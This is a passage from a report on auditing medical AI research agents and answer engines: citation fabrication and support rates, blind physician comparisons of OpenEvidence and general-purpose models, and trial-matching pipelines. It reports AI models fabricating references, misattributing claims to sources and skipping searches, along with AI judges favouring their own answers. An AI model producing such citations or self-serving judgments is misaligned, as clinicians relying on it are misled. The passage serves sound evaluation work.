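Trial registration numbers are safer in this respect. Their eight-digit format allows 100 million numbers, and the registry has used under 1% of them, so an invented one will usually match no trial. In Jeong's test, GLM-5.1 fabricated about 15% of its identifiers, and most of the fabricated ones were trial numbers. The Cleveland oncologist would catch that kind of error as soon as she looked up the trial.

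Auditors make mistakes at this level too. Jeong's first pass overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it counted a paper as missing whenever a database temporarily refused the request after receiving too many at once. After correction, about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%) had identifiers that did not exist.

### Whether the details match

A wrong page number is a nuisance, but a wrong author or title can stop a reader from finding the paper, and a wrong year can make a superseded study look current. In the neurocritical-care test, GPT-5.3 made 42 of these errors, compared with 27 fabrications.

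Keplinger and colleagues (2025), whose results Wong and colleagues summarize, had five deep research agents write a dermatology literature review. OpenAI's agent had the most accurate references, of which about 95% could be identified and about 70% were completely correct. In the reviews from Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from Perplexity's, roughly 47% to 50% of references had fake authors or titles. Keplinger and colleagues also compared the cited statements in OpenAI's review with the cited papers. More than half of the statements contained at least one inaccuracy or misrepresentation, such as a misread result, a finding taken out of context, or a detail that the paper did not contain.

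At those rates, a report with 40 references from OpenAI's agent would have:

- 0.95 × 40 = 38 references that a reader could find
- 0.70 × 40 = 28 that were fully correct
- 38 − 28 = 10 that a reader could find despite a wrong detail
- 40 − 38 = 2 that a reader could not find at all

The support figure applies to statements, not references, so it cannot simply be added to this list. Suppose that each reference follows one statement and that exactly half of the 40 statements are accurate. If the two kinds of error fell on the same statements as far as possible, 20 statements would be accurate and carry a fully correct reference. If they fell on different statements, 8 would (28 + 20 − 40). The published percentages allow any number from 8 to 20.

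The percentages also don't show whether the sentence about eight months is accurate, because they are averages over a batch and errors are not evenly spread. Grok-4's references in the neurocritical-care test are an extreme case. All ten on raised pressure inside the skull were fully accurate, but nine of the ten on bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm did not exist. Grok's average, 50% fabricated, was far from the rate in either list. The dermatology figures also come from one subject and from 2025 versions of the agents. Nothing in a finished report marks the ten references with a wrong detail or the twenty misreported statements, which have the same format and confident tone as the rest. The oncologist has to read the cited paper to learn whether a sentence is accurate.

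Specialists can sometimes spot the errors without looking anything up. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (2025), Ong, Merle and colleagues had four tools each write a review of the team's own field, oculomics, which uses signs in the eye to detect disease elsewhere in the body. OpenAI's agent wrote the best one. One reviewer thought a mid-tier journal would probably accept it, and non-expert readers struggled to tell it from a human's work.

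The experts found references to articles that did not exist, some credited to real researchers, and to real articles with slightly altered titles. The text described prospective trials that nobody had run and wrongly claimed that no AI medical device in the field had regulatory approval. Ong and colleagues got fewer invented references when they put a list of essential papers in the prompt. An oncologist could do the same with the two or three reports she already knows.

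This was an informal test on one subject in early 2025, and Ong and colleagues give no error rates. It is useful because it exposed errors that a check of references alone would miss. Several sections had no citations, and this became more common towards the end of the longer reviews. An auditor who works through a reference list would never check those sections. In places, the agent had also paraphrased existing reviews instead of going back to the original studies. Such a citation can pass at all three levels even though the reader gets a third-hand account of the trial.

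### Whether the paper supports the sentence

Checking by hand whether a cited paper supports a claim is slow, since someone has to read each paper. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references*, automated this check with a system called SourceCheckup. They took 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient site, the physicians' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and five models answered the questions with sources.

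GPT-4 then split each answer into statements that a checker could test one at a time. The sentence "Two patients with the same second mutation responded, one of them for eight months" would become roughly three statements: two patients had the mutation, both responded, and one response lasted eight months. The software downloaded every source listed in the answer and asked GPT-4 whether each source supported each statement. A statement counted as supported if at least one of those sources backed it.

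Under this rule, a statement passes even when the source that supports it is attached to a different sentence. But the rule may wrongly fail a statement that combines sources. If each of the two sources describes one patient, neither alone shows that both responded, so that statement could fail even though the two reports together prove it. Doctors want research agents to combine evidence, and a pair-by-pair check is poorly suited to sentences that do.

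Between about 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that no listed source supported. GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. If each of five statements in an answer had an independent 70% chance of support, only 17% of answers (0.7⁵) would be fully supported. The actual share was a little over half, so either the answers had very few statements or the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers.

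Those answers date from January 2024. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (2026), the 2025 version of the study covered seven models and found the same range, and about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were still unsupported when it used web search.

To test GPT-4 as the checker, three US-licensed physicians judged 284 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, more often than the physicians agreed with one another on average. GPT-4 also did well at splitting the answers into statements. A physician found all 330 sampled statements in the original answers and only six that GPT-4 had missed.

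The 284 pairs came only from the Mayo Clinic and Reddit questions, though. Wu and colleagues did not have the physicians check pairs from UpToDate, the one source written for doctors, where a claim is more likely to turn on a subgroup or a dose. And 88% agreement sounds better than it is, because two checkers who mark most pairs "supported" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

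κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two checkers each marked 80% of pairs as supported, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance. An observed agreement of 88% would then give κ = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63, which is decent but well below what would make the checkers interchangeable.

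Jeong's 2026 audit used newer models and a harder setting. It tested three agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on unanswered biomedical questions. The agents used ten tools, including PubMed and the trial registry. For each citation to a real paper, GLM-5.1 rated whether the paper supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, based on its title and abstract. Claude Opus 4.7 then rated the whole set again.

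| Agent's model | Identifier exists | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not (GLM-5.1 as judge) | Does not (Opus 4.7 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 99.3% | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The middle columns show the first judge's verdicts, and GLM-5.1's row is based on only 97 citations. Jeong emphasizes the 15.9% of citations that led to the wrong paper, but the 46.7% in the "partly" column may matter more in a clinic. A citation can partly support a claim about response in the brain if the paper reports only that a lung tumour shrank, or if it tested the same drug at twice the dose. The first judge found that little more than a third of the citations fully supported their claims.

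The two software judges gave different rates but agreed fairly well on which citations failed (κ = 0.755, on 118 citations). Agreement with people was lower. In a small check by non-experts, kappa was only 0.29 and 0.51, and the people flagged fewer citations than the judges did. Jeong has yet to run the comparison with medical experts and treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge. A software error in splitting out the claims also left about 11% of them as bare fragments of references, which the judge marked as unsupported because they contained no claim. Jeong corrected the error before calculating the final rates, but an auditor who missed a similar one would wrongly count those fragments as the agent's failures.

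When the judge had the full text of 149 papers, it marked 16.1% as unsupportive, almost the same share as when it read only abstracts. Reading only abstracts could miss support for a claim that appears elsewhere in the paper, such as in a table.

Checkers seem reliable at spotting a paper on the wrong subject but much less reliable at judging one that only partly fits the claim. The judge that Saqlain used accepted 21 of 25 papers that experts had matched to a claim and rejected all 25 deliberate mismatches. Even a judge that does well on such clear cases may be poor at deciding whether "responded" fairly summarizes six weeks on a reduced dose.

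In a study outside medicine, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. They tested whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the claim's subject, and whether it supported the specific facts. GPT-5.4's links worked 100% of the time and 93.7% were on topic, but only 47.7% of its claims passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest fact-check score, 76.8%, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest among the leading companies' models, 38.9%. A topic-only measure like MedProbeBench's misses citations that are on topic but don't support the claim.

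The fact-check scores are probably too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so an agent's own linking remarks could count as unsupported claims. They also counted a claim as a failure when the judge was uncertain. Even so, the large gap between the topic and fact scores is hard to dismiss, because both checks used the same passages.

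### Whether fabrication is a solved problem

Wong and colleagues write that the latest models have "largely solved" the problem of blatantly fabricated references, but that subtler faults remain, such as correct references attached to unsupported claims. If so, clinicians could stop checking whether a paper exists and spend the time checking what it says.

There is good evidence that tools cite real references when they search a medical database and copy the reference from the record. OpenEvidence's 4,979 references are the best example. The evidence is weaker for deep research agents that write their own web links. Rao and colleagues estimated that Google's agent made up 13.3% of its 11,309 links and OpenAI's made up 3.5% of its 4,121. The combined rate was 10.7%, about twice the 4.8% for eight ordinary models with search. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may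 do better.

Dead links, including links to pages that once existed, were unusually common in medicine. They made up 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on medical questions, 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Software can remove most dead links before a reader sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept putting flagged links back, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors.

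Agents that have search tools do not always use them. In Jeong's test, DeepSeek-V4 answered 31% of one large set of questions without searching. On a harder set, it did so 62% of the time and GLM-5.1 did so 65% of the time. An oncologist who asks a research agent an unusual question could therefore get references from the model's memory, the condition under which Seifi and Seyfi found 28% fabrications. Jeong's behaviour counts cover only the three open-weight models, so the agents from OpenAI and Google may behave differently. Clinicians can check the search log, if the product shows one.

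The line between fabrication and misreporting is also less clear than Wong and colleagues suggest. When a model makes up a PubMed number that happens to belong to a paper on children's eyeglasses, the citation passes an existence check and is counted as misattributed in a support check. For practical purposes, though, the model invented the reference rather than misreading a paper, and some of the 99.3% of identifiers that passed Jeong's existence check may be of this type. Giving the model a search tool largely prevents this. In Saqlain's test, 67% of the papers that the search agents cited were relevant to the claim, compared with 1% of those cited from memory, and the agents almost never cited a paper that they had not retrieved. A third of their citations were still irrelevant, and the agents used an average of fewer than two of the four searches allowed per claim.

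Every audit that looked for the problem supports the other half of the view, that misreporting remains. Its frequency is much less certain. The rate is 11% or 16%, depending on the judge, if only citing the wrong paper counts as failure, and over 60% if partial support counts too. Keplinger's figure of more than half falls inside that range and comes from checking a finished review by a commercial agent.

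Misreporting is harder to fix because the error can enter at several points. *Who is the Agent to Blame* (2026) traced faults through three open-source research systems in which several agents pass material along. In the system with a smaller model, agents invented content at every stage. In the two systems with stronger models, the main fault was in the orchestrator, which attached citations wrongly. Targeted fixes raised the share of claims that their sources supported by only about 5 percentage points, whereas the link checker removed more than four-fifths of dead links in all three models. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), cited in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature*, found a possible reason for such errors. In a model that retrieves documents, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

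More searching may make citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues ran two models with limits of 2 to 150 tool calls per question. From the lowest limit to the highest, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, while the shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that models mix up passages more often when they have more of them to work with. Their method may exaggerate the drop if longer reports contain more uncited sentences, which the software assigns to the next citation. Repeated searching did help agents reach correct answers in MedBrowseComp. Both results can be true, because an agent that reads more pages is more likely to see the right one but also more likely to credit its finding to the wrong one.

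It is still unclear whether OpenEvidence's references support its answers, because Lotan and colleagues checked only whether the 4,979 references existed. A later audit could not rely on asking the same questions again to recover those references, because they can change. *OpenEvidence*, a review for Canadian clinicians, reports that the product's longer "deep consult" answer to one question about cervical screening had ten new references when the reviewers repeated the question a month later on the same account. An auditor would have to save each answer with its references and check whether they support it.

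A clinician cannot read 40 papers for one patient. Wong and colleagues advise checking some of the statements most likely to affect treatment against the original papers or guidelines. For the Cleveland patient, the oncologist would probably check the two case reports and the registry entry of any trial on the list, looking for the second mutation, the dose, how long the response lasted and whether the tumours in the brain shrank too.

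## Blind comparisons judged by physicians

A report on the Cleveland patient could give poor advice even if every reference supports its sentence. It might recommend a drug that her tumour already resists, or fail to mention that her brain tumours change the choice. Judging the advice itself takes specialists. In a blind comparison, they don't know which system wrote which answer, so a doctor who likes a product can't score it higher because of its name.

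The ratings still depend on who the raters are, which questions they get and how they score the answers. In June 2026, two teams ran blind comparisons that included both OpenEvidence and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ranked the two systems in opposite orders.

### An NIH research agent against three commercial products

Wang and colleagues designed DeepER-Med, the NIH agent, around the evidence-based medicine practice of deciding how far to trust a study before using it. The planning module, one of three, splits a question into sub-questions that run from basic to specific. When asked for the earliest imaging signs of macular telangiectasia type 2, an eye disease, it lists the kinds of scan doctors use, looks up what each one shows, and then works out which signs appear earliest.

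In the second module, several agents search PubMed, the trial registry and other medical sources, then screen each study against fixed criteria for its relevance, the strength of its type of evidence and the quality of its methods. Wang and colleagues consider this appraisal step the main difference from commercial agents, which seldom disclose why they include or exclude a paper. The synthesis module filters the evidence again using the user's limits, then writes a short answer, a longer report and a reference list.

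Case reports rank near the bottom of most scales of evidence. A filter for strong evidence that improves an answer about a common disease might therefore discard the only two papers about the Cleveland patient's second mutation.

Eleven biomedical experts contributed 100 questions from 11 disease areas to test the system. Only 24 were directly clinical, while 54 concerned the biology of a disease and 22 the steps between biology and treatment. The team put each question to DeepER-Med, OpenAI's deep research agent, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode with Deep Search, gave all the answers the same layout, and had the experts rate them blind.

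| Questions out of 100 | DeepER-Med | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate answer | 77 | 69 |
| Relevant references | 81 | 59 |
| Good analysis | 67 | 47 |
| Chosen as the best answer, ties included | 60 | 43 |
| Chosen alone as the best answer | 27 | 19 |

DeepER-Med's reports had better references and analysis than its rivals', but may not have been more accurate. Its lead in accuracy, 77 to 69, could be due to chance, because the difference would have a standard error of about 6 points if these were two separate samples of 100. Its leads of 22 points in references and 20 points in analysis are too large to be due to chance.

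The eleven experts who wrote the questions and judged the answers are all authors of the DeepER-Med paper. Blinding hides a system's name, but someone who has worked on a system for months may still recognize its style, and may also tend to ask the kind of question it was built for. The team then turned the answers the experts preferred into the benchmark's reference answers. Because the experts preferred DeepER-Med's answers most often, later systems may score better if they write the way it does.

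Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the system on public question sets. On the set of 500 yes, no or maybe questions, the system answered 24 more correctly when it worked with sub-questions, but only five more with the background passage that came with each question. The planning step therefore seems useful, although MedPrompt, an older method without the elaborate workflow, scored higher on the same set (82.0% against 79.2% for DeepER-Med). In another test, the system found 96.5% of the studies that the test's makers had drawn their hypotheses from, and it confirmed 91.3% of the true hypotheses. These figures don't measure how often it would confirm a false hypothesis.

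The last test used eight cases from a tumour board at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, six of confirmed or suspected lung cancer and two of prostate cancer. Three clinicians compared the system's conclusions with the board's recommendations and judged seven consistent. The exception was a man with prostate cancer and a mutation in the NBN gene, for which the evidence is still changing. The clinicians also found gaps in the literature behind three of the eight answers, including two that agreed with the board.

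Agreement in seven of eight cases is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The study tested no other system on these cases, so a plain web search might have done as well. The clinicians also supplied the clinical questions and co-wrote the paper. Their standard was agreement with the board, which is a reasonable stand-in for good advice but doesn't measure how the patients fared.

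### General-purpose models ahead of medical products

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared two medical answer engines and three general-purpose models in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. The engines were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which Wolters Kluwer built on its physicians' reference. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

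The NYU team used three sets of questions. On 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was much wider on 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations released by OpenAI, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

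Physicians did not grade these two sets. The multiple-choice answers were either right or wrong, and a panel of three AI models graded the HealthBench responses. According to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the peer reviewers objected that developers may have trained general-purpose models on the published answers. The team responded by adding 100 real clinical queries that NYU physicians had typed into the hospital's own privacy-compliant version of GPT.

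Twelve physicians rated the answers to these queries blind for correctness, completeness, clarity and avoidance of harm, with three physicians rating each answer. The general-purpose models again scored highest. OpenEvidence only tied with the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

This third set is the best evidence in the study because its queries were unpublished, so no developer could have trained on them. Two outside experts agreed, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education. It is also the smallest set and the one that other researchers can't repeat, because the NYU team released its scoring guide and sample questions but not all 100.

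### OpenEvidence's objections and the replies

OpenEvidence attacked the study within days on X and LinkedIn and wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and a public apology. It objected to the data and the grading, and questioned the study team's motives.

Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, argues that the public tests compared models that had seen the answers with one whose makers had chosen not to train on them. The peer reviewers had raised much the same objection, and the NYU team acknowledged the problem. This problem weakens the MedQA and HealthBench results a good deal, but it can't explain the result on the 100 unpublished queries.

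Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, objects to AI models grading HealthBench because they "tend to reward family resemblance", meaning that they favour answers written like their own. GPT, whose maker designed HealthBench, did score highest. But Gemini and Claude also beat OpenEvidence, by 17 and 14 points, so a bias towards GPT alone would not explain the ranking. Bonis's objection holds only if AI graders favour the style of general-purpose models as a group.

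OpenEvidence complained that the NYU team didn't explain how it picked the 100 queries. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and criticized the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for grading. Both points are fair. Blinding the raters doesn't correct an unbalanced choice of questions.

OpenEvidence's most serious charge is an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company says the NYU researchers had asked it for an API, which lets other software query OpenEvidence directly, to power a medical AI of their own. It says it refused because the result would be a competing product, and that the paper then "coincidentally appeared". Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require. He declined to say more.

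Spichak notes that the team first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but this does not settle whether the refused request came earlier. Even if the company's account is right, the request would show a motive without showing a fault in the data. The motive is plausible because a hospital that has built its own tool on a general-purpose model would benefit from evidence that such models are good enough. OpenEvidence has a larger stake, because its $12 billion valuation depends on its being better than a chatbot.

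Ghassemi argues that when physicians give an overall impression of an answer, general-purpose models have an advantage because they write more fluently. Clarity was one of the four qualities the NYU physicians scored, so some of the models' lead could come from their prose. Rodman accepted that the study has limits but thought its results were consistent with much of the earlier research.

### OpenEvidence ahead of general-purpose models

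Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. The group posted results less than two weeks later. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey to physicians and paid those who completed it. The researchers work at universities and hospitals including the University of California, San Francisco, and Harvard, and none is affiliated with the company. Feng did the statistical analysis according to a plan fixed in advance, without knowing which system was which.

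The questions came from one week of use, 7 to 14 June 2026. After removing follow-up questions, questions in other languages and requests for paperwork, the company sampled 100 from US physicians in each of 36 specialties. A language model reworded each one slightly to protect privacy. The 620 that received at least one rating make up the public data set, Real-POCQi ("real-world point-of-care queries").

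OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question through their APIs, and the general-purpose models could search the web. None ran as a deep research agent. A physician in the matching specialty compared two of the answers side by side in an identical layout and, for each of five qualities, chose the better one or "about equal". The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

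For each system, Feng and colleagues calculated a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The win difference runs from −100%, for a system that always loses, to 100%, for one that always wins. A system that won 42% of its comparisons, lost 18% and tied the rest would have a win difference of 24%. The table shows the main results, from the 100 physicians who saw only the text of the answers.

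| Win difference | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% |
| Clinical utility | 29.6% | 3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% |
| Source quality | 38.8% | −2.7% | −14.1% | −22.1% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 3.1% | −3.8% | −30.2% |
| Verifiability | 26.2% | 0.5% | −8.6% | −18.0% |

Physicians preferred OpenEvidence on every quality, by margins far too large to be due to chance. They found it more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons between the two, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equally accurate in the rest. Many of the preferences were mild, though. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell from 24.7% to 9.6%.

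The accuracy ratings show which answer looked right to a specialist. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, which is enough time to read and score two answers but not to look up a dose or open a guideline. They also rated source quality and verifiability without seeing any citations, so they had to rely on whatever guidelines or papers the text mentioned. The other 49 physicians did see citations, and among them OpenEvidence's lead in verifiability was 59.7%. Feng and colleagues treat that figure as secondary because a distinctive citation style could reveal which product wrote the answer.

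Physicians who rated the same pair of answers often disagreed. Weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for verifiability. Averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be reliable, but a single rating is weak evidence about any one answer.

Answer length mattered a great deal. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2% in those pairs and 2.1% when its answer was longer. Claude and Gemini also did much worse with shorter answers. GPT-5.5 may have come last partly because its answers were brief, though a busy doctor might prefer them that way. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one, with a win difference of 17.2%.

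OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. The company's lead in accuracy was 33.8% among account holders and 22.6% among the others. Familiarity with the product's style therefore seems to have helped it, but it led clearly in both groups.

### Why the rankings clash

The use of newer general-purpose models in Real-POCQi can't account for the conflicting results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies, and it beat OpenEvidence at NYU but lost to it in Real-POCQi. Real-POCQi used later versions of GPT and Claude than NYU did, which should have helped those models. A change in OpenEvidence is harder to rule out, because the company updates the product continually and gives no version numbers. Feng and colleagues used the version running on 15 June.

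The source of the questions probably explains more. NYU's queries came from doctors who chose to ask GPT, and Real-POCQi's came from doctors who chose to ask OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good at and bring it that kind of question, so each study may have favoured the kind of tool its questions were written for. Rodman, for example, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, a sample of OpenEvidence queries will contain many lookups.

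Oermann has also said that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, and Palmer describes those in Real-POCQi as far longer. But the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are each a single sentence, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?" Most have an answer in a textbook or a guideline, and none resembles the Cleveland oncologist's question.

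Both teams used questions from HealthBench, so their results on it can be partly compared. NYU's AI graders scored OpenEvidence 25 points below GPT. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy. The rankings were opposite even though the questions came from the same source, so the teams' grading methods must matter too, unless OpenEvidence had changed a great deal.

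The teams also graded the real queries differently. NYU's twelve physicians came from one institution, and the team is not known to have matched them to questions in their specialties. They scored each answer alone on a four-point scale. Real-POCQi's physicians worked in 36 states, judged questions in their fields, and compared answers side by side. A cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice that an answer about heart failure doesn't say which patients a drug is dangerous for. Side-by-side comparison is better at detecting small differences, but it can't show whether the winning answer was good enough to act on.

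Each team's choice of qualities to score may also have biased the result. NYU included clarity, which suits a fluent chatbot, while Feng and colleagues included source quality and verifiability, which suit a product built to cite medical journals. But OpenEvidence also led on accuracy and completeness, so the choice of qualities can't explain its whole lead.

The NYU researchers had no API for the medical tools, so they typed in every query and recorded every response by hand. Feng and colleagues had an API for all four systems. They gave the general-purpose models little special instruction and concede that prompts tuned to each model might have improved its answers.

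Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers that the physicians saw. These AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so having AI graders is not enough on its own to explain NYU's HealthBench result. They did poorly on the rest of the ranking. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

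With four systems, there are six pairs to compare. Averaged over the five qualities, τ with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility. Combining the three judges did not help (τ = −0.07). Wang and colleagues got better results with an AI judge that they had calibrated on their experts' written comments. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the experts' across systems, so careful tuning may matter more than the choice of judge. Feng and colleagues released their questions, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has used all 620 to examine self-preference in eight models.

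A third set of questions came from real consultations that doctors had sent to specialists, rather than from either product's users. ARISE, a research network whose members include Stanford physicians, assembled more than 1,000 of these questions and rated how much harm each plausible response could do. In the version of 13 July, according to Palmer, four medical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. Most of the severe errors were omissions of something critical.

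This result favours the medical products on safety, and it is the best available evidence that OpenEvidence's win in Real-POCQi was not due only to questions that favoured it. However, ARISE had already published sample cases and its scoring guide when the companies agreed to provide APIs, so they could have prepared. The four medical products did not include UpToDate's. The differences among them were not statistically significant, but Doximity, one of the four companies, advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence.

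### Where OpenEvidence loses accuracy

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, covers eleven peer-reviewed evaluations up to January 2026, before either of the June comparisons, and gives a better idea of which questions OpenEvidence handles badly. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that a guideline answers, and it avoided fabricated citations, as the reference audits also found. Its accuracy varied on complex cases and between clinical fields, and it sometimes misinterpreted a paper it had cited correctly.

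The reviewers also found that OpenEvidence reinforced doctors' decisions more often than it changed them. The doctors may usually have been right, or the product may find support for whatever the question already assumes. The studies are too few and too narrow to tell which.

OpenEvidence's answers may be weaker outside the United States. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and rated the results themselves, without blinding. They called about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate but gave a lower score, 73%, for comprehensiveness. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. Common conditions are an easy test, so these scores probably overstate how well the product performs.

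Drug errors are a particular concern because a plausible wrong dose is easy to miss. University of Wisconsin researchers found that OpenEvidence had given a dangerously high dose and misread research about medications, according to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Physicians who spend two minutes comparing two answers could miss such a mistake, especially about a drug they seldom prescribe.

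The Cleveland oncologist's question is complex, and the field has little evidence. It is closer to Wang and colleagues' research questions than to the lookups in Real-POCQi. On those research questions, the experts chose OpenEvidence's answer as the best less often than they chose the answer from OpenAI's deep research agent, and when they did choose OpenEvidence's, it was usually tied with another system's. The two results are compatible, because an engine built for fast answers from guidelines could easily win on everyday questions and lose on questions that take many searches.

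The results of both June studies may soon be out of date. According to TechTarget, Osler, one of the models OpenEvidence released in September, is an upgrade intended to become the platform's default. The company now cites Feng and colleagues' study as the standard for judging clinical tools. Anyone can run the 620 public questions through the new model, but the physicians rated only the old answers, and rating the new ones would require another panel of specialists.

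## How trial matching works and how it scores on test cases

The blind comparisons tested answers to medical questions. Finding a trial for the Cleveland patient is a different task, because each trial has its own conditions and her oncologist needs to know which trials' conditions she meets. Most research on this task is on matching pipelines, which are built for the purpose and, unlike deep research agents, run a fixed series of steps. The results in this section come from pipelines unless otherwise noted.

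### From patient summary to ranked list

*Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT, an NIH pipeline that later teams often use for comparison. It takes a short written summary of the patient and returns a ranked list of trials.

A pipeline starts by extracting the relevant facts from a patient's record. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Kentucky that sorts the record into 14 categories, including stage, gene changes, past treatment, laboratory values and ZIP code. For the Cleveland patient, it would record both MET mutations and her earlier treatments. TrialGPT uses a language model to turn the patient summary into up to 32 search keywords, with the most important first.

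The next step is to query the registry. Early versions of the Kentucky system found few trials, even though the model had extracted each diagnosis correctly. The registry's entries use different names for the same disease, and Leach and colleagues found that its search did not treat the names as equivalent. A query for "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus" could miss trials listed under "non-small cell lung cancer". They instead searched several times, first with the exact diagnosis and then with broader names and synonyms, and merged the results. For 30 invented patients, this found an average of 950 trials each, about ten times as many as before. Most of those trials would be unsuitable, but software screens them first, so a longer list adds computing time rather than work for a coordinator. The Cleveland patient's search also needs broader categories, because she might qualify for a trial registered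 under "advanced solid tumours", which no synonym for lung cancer would match.

TrialGPT searches its own copy of the trial records and ranks them in two ways for each keyword. One method, BM25, scores the words that the keyword and the record share. The other, MedCPT, compares their meaning, so it can match two names for one disease. TrialGPT then adds up a score for each trial:

score = sum, over all keywords and both rankings, of 1 / (i × (rank + 20))

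Here i is the keyword's place in the model's list. A trial that ranks first in both rankings gets 2 × 1/21, or 0.095, if the keyword is first in the list, and 0.0095 if it is tenth. The weighting stops trials for a minor complaint from filling the results, but it also makes the scores depend heavily on the model's ordering. If the model put the second MET mutation tenth, a trial designed for exactly that mutation would get a tenth of the credit it would get if the mutation were listed first.

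Jin and colleagues found 86.2% of the relevant trials in the top 500 results when they searched with keywords from GPT-4, compared with 50.0% when they searched with the patient summary itself.

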